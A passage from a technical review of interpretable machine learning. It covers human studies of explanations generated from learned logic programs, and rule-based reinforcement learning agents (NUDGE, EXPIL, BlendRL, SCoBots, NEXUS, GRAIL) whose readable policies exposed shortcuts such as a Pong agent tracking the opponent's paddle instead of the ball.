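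The descriptions do suggest how a long explanation could cause harm. Nobody described the three-move strategy well, whether or not they had been given an explanation. A player who remembers only "make one pair" may choose a bad move that a little thought would have ruled out. Ai and co-authors also attribute the harm to people learning only part of the strategy.

Even the helpful explanations rarely enabled people to state the strategy themselves. In the online group, 2 of the 37 descriptions of the two-move strategy from people who had received explanations were good, compared with 1 of 33 from people who hadn't.

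### Teaching the parts first

If people can take in only a few rules at a time, it may help to teach a program in parts. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. Participants arranged fruits by weight, using a balance that compared two at a time. Half learned to merge two sorted rows before learning to sort, and the other half learned to sort first. Some participants in each half also saw explanations of merging, based on rules that a version of Metagol had learned.

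The researchers expected merging first to work better for the same reason that an invented predicate can speed up a search. If merging is already known, the learned program for sorting shrinks from five rules to three, although the number of predicates rises from six to eight. In their simplified comparison, this reduces the number of possibilities from 6^5 = 7,776 to 8^3 = 512.

The analysis covered 79 of the 124 people recruited online, chosen because their scores on a reasoning test were close to average. Those who learned merging first sorted more accurately (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on how accurately people merged or sorted.

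The order of the tests may account for part of this result. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned merging first had just practised sorting, while the others had worked on merging since practising it. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate the benefit of a good teaching order from the tendency to remember recent material better.

Ai and colleagues also compared the order in which people weighed the fruits with 24 versions of known sorting algorithms. Among those who learned merging first and received explanations, 7 of 20 used something like quicksort at least once in training, and 13 did so in the test. Quicksort is an efficient method that splits a list around a chosen item and then sorts each part. They take this increase as evidence that explanations helped people find better strategies.

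But training had four sorting problems and the test had eight, so people had twice as many chances to use quicksort in the test. The share of answers that resembled quicksort rose much less, from 17.5 to 23.8 per cent. The researchers also examined several algorithms in each group and reported the clearest changes, which makes it more likely that some of those changes arose by chance.

### Explanations written by language models

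The explanations in the Island Game and sorting experiments needed handwritten templates. LENS, which Muggleton and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses language models instead. Hopper, a system that uses Popper's approach, learned the program to be explained, which was a strategy for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. The strategy is to choose the test that comes closest to halving the set of parts that could be faulty. With eight such parts, a test that splits them into two groups of four yields one bit of information, compared with about 0.54 bits for a test that separates one part from the other seven.

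LENS explains such a program in three steps. Language models trained on code describe each part in plain English, another model combines their descriptions into one explanation, and three models score the results. The scoring models rated these explanations above the hand-written templates from the earlier experiments. However, when the researchers checked the best-scoring explanations themselves, they found that some were wrong because they ignored the structure of the circuit.

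They then tested the explanations on 100 people recruited online and excluded 17 for slow answers, which left 58 who had received explanations and 25 who had not. All practised on circuits and then chose tests in three settings: circuits, blocked water pipes, and a search for a number in an ordered list. The explanations made no significant difference in any of the three (p = 0.13, 0.47 and 0.15).

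Participants chose better tests than random guessing would have, so they either learned from the practice or found the task easy to begin with. The researchers suggest that the task was too simple to need an explanation, or that the explanations were too demanding for it. The groups were also small and uneven, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

The researchers had chosen the explanations from the quarter that the language models scored highest. High scores from such models therefore don't guarantee that an explanation will help people learn.

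### How far the results apply to large programs

*Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (*STL*, 2023) reports a test of how well people interpret temporal logic, a notation for stating what a system must always or eventually do. The participants included experts in formal methods and people with no training in them. Temporal logic statements were not inherently easy for people to interpret, and the experts overestimated how easy they were. Temporal logic differs from the if-then rules that ILP systems learn, but the result is a reason to test whether people understand a formal statement rather than rely on its precision or on experts' confidence.

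The experiments on learned rules and strategies provide little direct evidence about how well people understand large programs. The longest program that students read, great-grandparent without its helper, had eight rules, all of the same form. No one read a program with dozens of invented predicates, such as those that gradient descent can produce when it has 50 or 150 templates. The family experiment tested only one invented predicate, which had an everyday meaning, so it does not show how well people would understand several that depend on one another and match no familiar concept.

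People may still be able to use a program of more than four rules when they don't have to remember it. The cognitive window concerns learning a strategy and then applying it from memory, whereas someone checking a medical diagnosis or a loan decision can keep the rules on the screen and follow only those that led to the conclusion. None of these experiments asked people to check a trace from a large program, so they can't show how much easier that would be.

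The choice of participants also limits the results. The students in the family and chemistry experiments knew Prolog, unlike most doctors or judges. The Island Game and sorting experiments used people recruited online and excluded those whose initial scores were far from average. Experts in the subject might recognize an invented predicate that means nothing to a student, but they might also bring assumptions that aren't in the rules.

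The tests also measured whether people could apply a definition, not whether they could tell if it was correct. In the chemistry experiment, Metagol's four rules were correct, so a student who followed them exactly would get every answer right. If one rule had been wrong, following the rules exactly would have led to wrong answers. To find the mistake, the student would have had to check the rules against the examples or some knowledge of chemistry, which none of the questions required.

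## Inspecting and correcting game-playing agents through rules

Video games allow a more direct test of whether reading rules exposes faults, because researchers can change a game and see whether an agent fails in the way its rules suggest. The agents in these tests learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting their behaviour to collect more reward, such as points. An agent's policy is its way of choosing an action in each situation. Most policies are neural networks, and a high score doesn't show why a network chooses its actions.

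### How a logical policy chooses a move

A logical policy consists of weighted rules whose heads are actions. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, introduced NUDGE, a system that learns such policies. In GetOut, one of its test games, the player has to pick up a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. NUDGE learned five rules for it, including these two, with their weights in front:

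```
0.574  jump(X)  ← closeby(O1,O2), type(O1,agent), type(O2,enemy)
0.291  right(X) ← not_have_key(X), on_left(O1,O2),
                  type(O1,agent), type(O2,key)
```

In words, the agent should jump if an enemy is close, and go right if it has no key and is to the left of one. Choosing a move takes four steps:

1. An object detector lists the objects in the frame, with their types and positions.
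2. A hand-written function for each predicate turns this list into soft truth values. The value of closeby, for example, depends on the distance between two objects.
3. Soft forward chaining, much like ∂ILP's, applies the weighted rules to these values and gives each action a score.
4. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose the key is to the right and an enemy is near, so closeby has a value of 0.9. The first rule gives jumping a score of about 0.574 × 0.9 = 0.52, and the second gives going right 0.29, so the agent will probably jump. If the enemy is far away and closeby falls to 0.1, the score for jumping drops to 0.06 and going right becomes more likely.

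### How NUDGE finds its rules

NUDGE uses a neural agent that already plays the game well to judge candidate rules. For each action, it starts with a rule that specifies only the types of object involved, then adds one atom at a time. It scores each candidate by how closely its choice of action agrees with the neural agent's, divided by how often its conditions hold. The division penalizes overly general rules. "Jump if there is an enemy" applies almost all the time, but the neural agent jumps only occasionally, so adding the atom closeby improves the score. NUDGE keeps the best candidates and extends them further.

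It then gives the surviving rules random weights and lets the logical policy play. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. After each move, NUDGE calculates

δ = reward + γ × (value of the new situation) − (value of the old one),

where γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, the move turned out better than expected, and training changes the rule weights to make it more likely. Rules that end up with low weights can be dropped.

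The weights are an essential part of the policy, so reading only the rules doesn't explain the agent's success. When Delfosse and colleagues set all the weights to 1 in Loot, a game about collecting keys and opening chests, the average score fell from 5.66 to 0.51, no better than random play.

They also tested agents on altered games without retraining them:

| Altered game | Random play | Neural agent | NUDGE |
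|---|---|---|---|
| GetOut with five enemies | −22.5 | −20.9 | 3.6 |
| Loot with new chest colours | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| 3Fishes with colour instead of size | −0.6 | −0.4 | 3.3 |

In the original 3Fishes, the player eats smaller fish and dodges bigger ones, while in the altered version colour determines which fish are safe. The researchers adapted NUDGE by replacing the predicate for "bigger" with one for "same colour". They made no equivalent change to the neural agent, so this row shows that rules are easy to edit, not that NUDGE learned the new game by itself.

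The published rules for the original 3Fishes also contain an apparent fault. Two of them have identical conditions but opposite actions:

```
0.445  down_to_dodge(X) ← is_bigger_than(O2,O1), on_left(O2,O1),
                          type(O1,agent), type(O2,fish)
0.601  up_to_eat(X)     ← is_bigger_than(O2,O1), on_left(O2,O1),
                          type(O1,agent), type(O2,fish)
```

Both rules apply when a bigger fish is to the left, so "to eat" can't be the right name for the second. The researchers added these names to make the rules clearer, and they are not part of NUDGE's output. Moving either up or down might avoid the fish, which could explain why NUDGE's agent still scored better than the neural one.

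### Inventing predicates for a game

NUDGE can use closeby only because someone has defined it. *EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024) extended NUDGE with predicate invention. The system starts with only distance, direction and a test for whether an object is absent. It records a trained agent playing, then divides distances and directions into narrow bands and makes each band a candidate predicate.

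For each action, EXPIL scores the candidates with the same two averages as NeSy-π. *Necessity* is how often the predicate holds when the trained agent takes the action, and *sufficiency* is how often it fails to hold when the agent does something else. EXPIL builds rules from bands with high necessity. It then joins bands that concern the same objects into a broader predicate and removes the least useful ones until sufficiency is high enough. In GetOut it joined four neighbouring distance bands, each 0.01 wide, into a predicate called invP1, and used it in this rule:

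```
jump(X) ← invP1(X), dir_[4,8)(enemy,player,X)
```

The invented predicate is true if the enemy is between 0.04 and 0.08 units away, which Sha and colleagues interpret as a safe distance for jumping. This predicate is more precise than closeby, and a reader can check the numbers against the game.

| Game | Random play | People | Neural agent | NUDGE without game-specific predicates | EXPIL | Rules in EXPIL's policy |
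|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetOut | −22.5 | 13.5 | 3.8 | −26.1 | 13.7 | 27 |
| Loot | 0.6 | 5.7 | 4.5 | −0.2 | 4.3 | 101 |
| 3Fishes | −0.7 | 2.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 59 |

EXPIL beat the neural agent clearly in GetOut and narrowly in 3Fishes, but did not beat it in Loot. The NUDGE column shows how much NUDGE's earlier success depended on hand-made predicates, as it had scored 5.66 in Loot with them. But EXPIL's policies are much longer. A person can quickly understand five rules for GetOut, but 27 rules about numerical bands need careful study. When several rules apply at once, the choice between them still depends on learned weights that the program does not explain.

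### Mixing rules with a neural policy

Rules are poorly suited to split-second control, such as lining up a shot. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, therefore combined a logical policy with a neural one that sees the raw image. The probability of each action is

β × (neural policy's probability) + (1 − β) × (logical policy's probability).

Another set of weighted rules determines β. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her. The blending rules give more weight to the neural policy when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close, and to the logical policy when nothing is nearby. If β is 0.8 and the two policies give punching probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the combined probability is 0.74. The language model GPT-4o wrote the rules, predicates and functions that evaluate them, and training adjusted the weights.

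The next table gives results on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100. DQN and PPO are purely neural agents.

| Game | DQN | PPO | NUDGE | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 98 | 26 | 112 | 474 |
| Seaquest | 61 | 15 | −4 | 95 |
| Donkey Kong | 4 | 28 | 2 | 48 |

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers, shoots enemies and must surface for oxygen. PPO learned to shoot but never surfaced, while BlendRL's rules made the submarine surface when oxygen ran low. When Shindo and colleagues removed the enemies or other hazards from all three games, PPO scored nothing in any of them. BlendRL still collected points, although its results varied widely between runs.

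A reader can see when BlendRL's neural policy has control but not why it acts as it does. To explain these actions, BlendRL offers only importance maps, a kind of saliency map. Such maps can be misleading, as Pong shows.

### The fault in Pong

In Pong, two players use paddles to hit a ball back and forth, and the first to score 21 points wins. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) found that agents could win while largely ignoring the ball.

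Their agents, called SCoBots, turn each frame into a list of objects and calculate relations such as distance and speed with hand-written functions. A small neural network learns to play from these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, which becomes the policy. Each path through the tree is in effect an if-then rule, though not a first-order one.

The researchers followed the path for one move in Pong and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The computer-controlled opponent is programmed to follow the ball, so its paddle indicates where the ball is. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the researchers found a correlation of 99.6 per cent between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. During training, following the opponent therefore worked almost as well as following the ball.

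The tree suggested a test in which the opponent is hidden but plays as usual. A person could still see the ball and return it. The scores of both the SCoBots and ordinary deep networks trained on images fell to the level of random play. Importance maps for the deep networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made the networks' reasoning look sensible, but the maps didn't show how the networks used those objects.

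To correct the fault, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agent without it. The table gives the average point difference per game, which is −20.7 for random play.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 16.4 | about the same as random play |
| Original SCoBot | 17.2 | about the same as random play |
| SCoBot without the opponent in its input | 17.5 | still plays successfully |

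The difference between 17.2 and 17.5 is well within the variation between runs, so the ordinary score revealed neither the fault nor its repair. The corrected agent does not see its opponent but wins by hitting steep shots that are hard to catch.

This repair is less direct than deleting a faulty rule from a logic program. Deleting the tests on the opponent's paddle would have left a tree that barely used the ball, so the agent had to learn again from better inputs. The researchers learned what to test by reading the tree, but the evidence that the deep networks had the same fault came from the altered game.

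Other faults were easier to see. Anyone watching Kangaroo could notice that the original SCoBots stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys without ever rescuing the joey, a strategy that scored about 90 per cent as well as a human player. An extra reward for moving towards the joey led the agents to complete the level every time and raised their average score from 2,777 to 4,050.

Such corrections can introduce new faults. In Skiing, the researchers first added a reward based on the agent's distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They fixed this by adding a reward for speed.

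### Later tests in altered games

The fault in Pong can also be found without rules. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports the same reliance on the opponent in a neural network trained to use few connections. The network still won every game 21–0 at a setting that removed many connections. But the network's inputs were named quantities, such as the heights of the paddles, and the fault was already known from the earlier work.

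*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended the hidden-opponent test to many Atari games. Most of its changes make a game easier, such as stopping all the cars on a road that a chicken has to cross. About 130 people practised 15 games and then played an altered version. Their scores rose in 13 games and fell in two. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, lost more than half its score in ten of the 15.

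SCoBots did better, with performance falling by less than 30 per cent in nine of the games, and colour changes hardly affected agents that work with lists of objects. Most changes to how a game works still caused large drops in performance. A readable policy can therefore contain shortcuts, as any other policy can, until someone finds and corrects them.

Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, limit what has to be read. In their system, NEXUS, short rules choose among skills such as "surface" or "rescue divers", and a neural network carries out each skill. A language model drafts the rules from the game's manual, along with a separate reward for each skill, and people check the results. The rules for Seaquest are:

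1. Surface if oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard.
2. Otherwise, fight if an enemy is close.
3. Otherwise, rescue a diver if one is available.
4. Otherwise, fight.

NUDGE uses 16 rules for the same game and checks about 24 conditions per decision, compared with three for NEXUS. The comparison unfairly favors NEXUS, because NUDGE's rules control every movement, while NEXUS leaves the movements to networks that people can't interpret. Emunds and colleagues didn't test whether people understand the rules.

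NEXUS agents rescued more divers in Seaquest than purely neural agents, which mostly shot enemies. Much of this difference probably comes from the skill rewards, which directly reward rescuing divers. A better test of the rules is to compare NEXUS with a version that has the same skills but uses a neural network to choose among them. In Atari games with the threats removed, this version coped less well than the agents with rules, which could stop selecting the skills for fighting.

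### Where the predicates and objects come from

A policy's rules are only as clear as the predicates in them. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) point out that even "left of" needs a different definition in each game. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only if the agent is on the same platform. In Seaquest, a diver's height doesn't matter, and in Skiing the agent has to compare its position with the midpoint between two flags. People usually write these definitions by hand.

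GRAIL learns predicate definitions instead of relying on hand-made ones. A language model supplies a general definition of a predicate such as "left", and training adapts it to increase the reward, with a penalty for changing it too much. Too strong a penalty keeps the definition from adapting to the game, but if the penalty is too weak, the predicate may no longer mean "left". This is another case where a system can get right answers using wrong symbols. GRAIL matched or beat agents with hand-made definitions in simplified games. In the full games, there was sometimes a trade-off between scoring higher and reaching the game's actual goal.

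Most of these experiments also assume nearly perfect object detection. SCoBots, for example, read the objects from the game's memory rather than from the screen. To imitate a real detector, Delfosse and colleagues hid 5 per cent of the objects and shifted the rest by a few pixels. Performance dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo, but they tested the neural version of the agent. The readable decision tree may be more fragile, because a small error in position can push a value across one of its thresholds and change the action.

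Some games can't be described by a list of objects alone. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player has to find a way through a maze, and the distance to a ghost means little if there is a wall in between. SCoBots have no predicate for walls or routes, so even a perfect reading of their rules couldn't show whether the agent understood the maze.
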